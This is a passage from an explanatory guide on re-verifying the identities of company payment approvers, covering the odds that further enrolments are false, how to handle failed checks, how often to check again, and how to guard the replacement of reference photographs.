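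The search matters because one false enrolment makes others more likely. In the previous section's example with shared causes, each of two enrolments had a 1% chance of being false, and the chance that both were false was 0.00108. If the company discovers that one is false, the chance that the other is too rises to 0.00108 / 0.01, or about 11%. With only 19 people left to check, the company can recheck them all, starting with those who enrolled without a teammate present.

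A failed check doesn't prove fraud, because the engineer may have changed his appearance or the examiner may have opened the wrong file. The company should suspend him immediately but let him attend a second check before accusing him. If he used a real person's identity, the company should warn that person using contact details it finds independently, because those on the account probably belong to the impostor.

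### Checking approvers again

Periodic re-verification repeats part of the identity check on people who have already enrolled. The simplest version compares a new live picture with the reference photograph. It can catch a finance manager who has lent her phone to her deputy, an accomplice who obtained a replacement credential, or someone who took over from a stand-in. It works better without notice, which gives a borrower less time to return the phone and a stand-in less time to travel.

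Re-verification doesn't catch an impostor who enrolled with his own face under someone else's name. To find him, the company needs new evidence, such as a statement from a former manager it hasn't contacted before. Re-verification also misses an approver who attends every check but takes orders from someone else, as members of Idena did when they rented out their accounts.

More frequent checks shorten the time a borrowed or stolen credential stays in use. If misuse starts at a random time and the next check catches it, it lasts six months on average with yearly checks and about six weeks with quarterly ones. Our company could check its six finance staff every quarter and its nine engineers once a year. Those 33 checks would take 11 hours a year at 20 minutes each. At NIST's maximum false non-match rate of 1 in 100, the company would reject a genuine approver about once every three years.

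The company should also repeat the check when an approver replaces a device, returns from long leave or moves into a job with more authority. Each time, it should ask the approver's manager whether the person still needs that authority.

When a genuine approver no longer matches an old photograph, the examiner may want to replace it. Replacing it should require the same evidence as replacing a phone, and the company should keep the old photograph. Otherwise an impostor who fails the check could have his own face stored as the reference and pass every later check.
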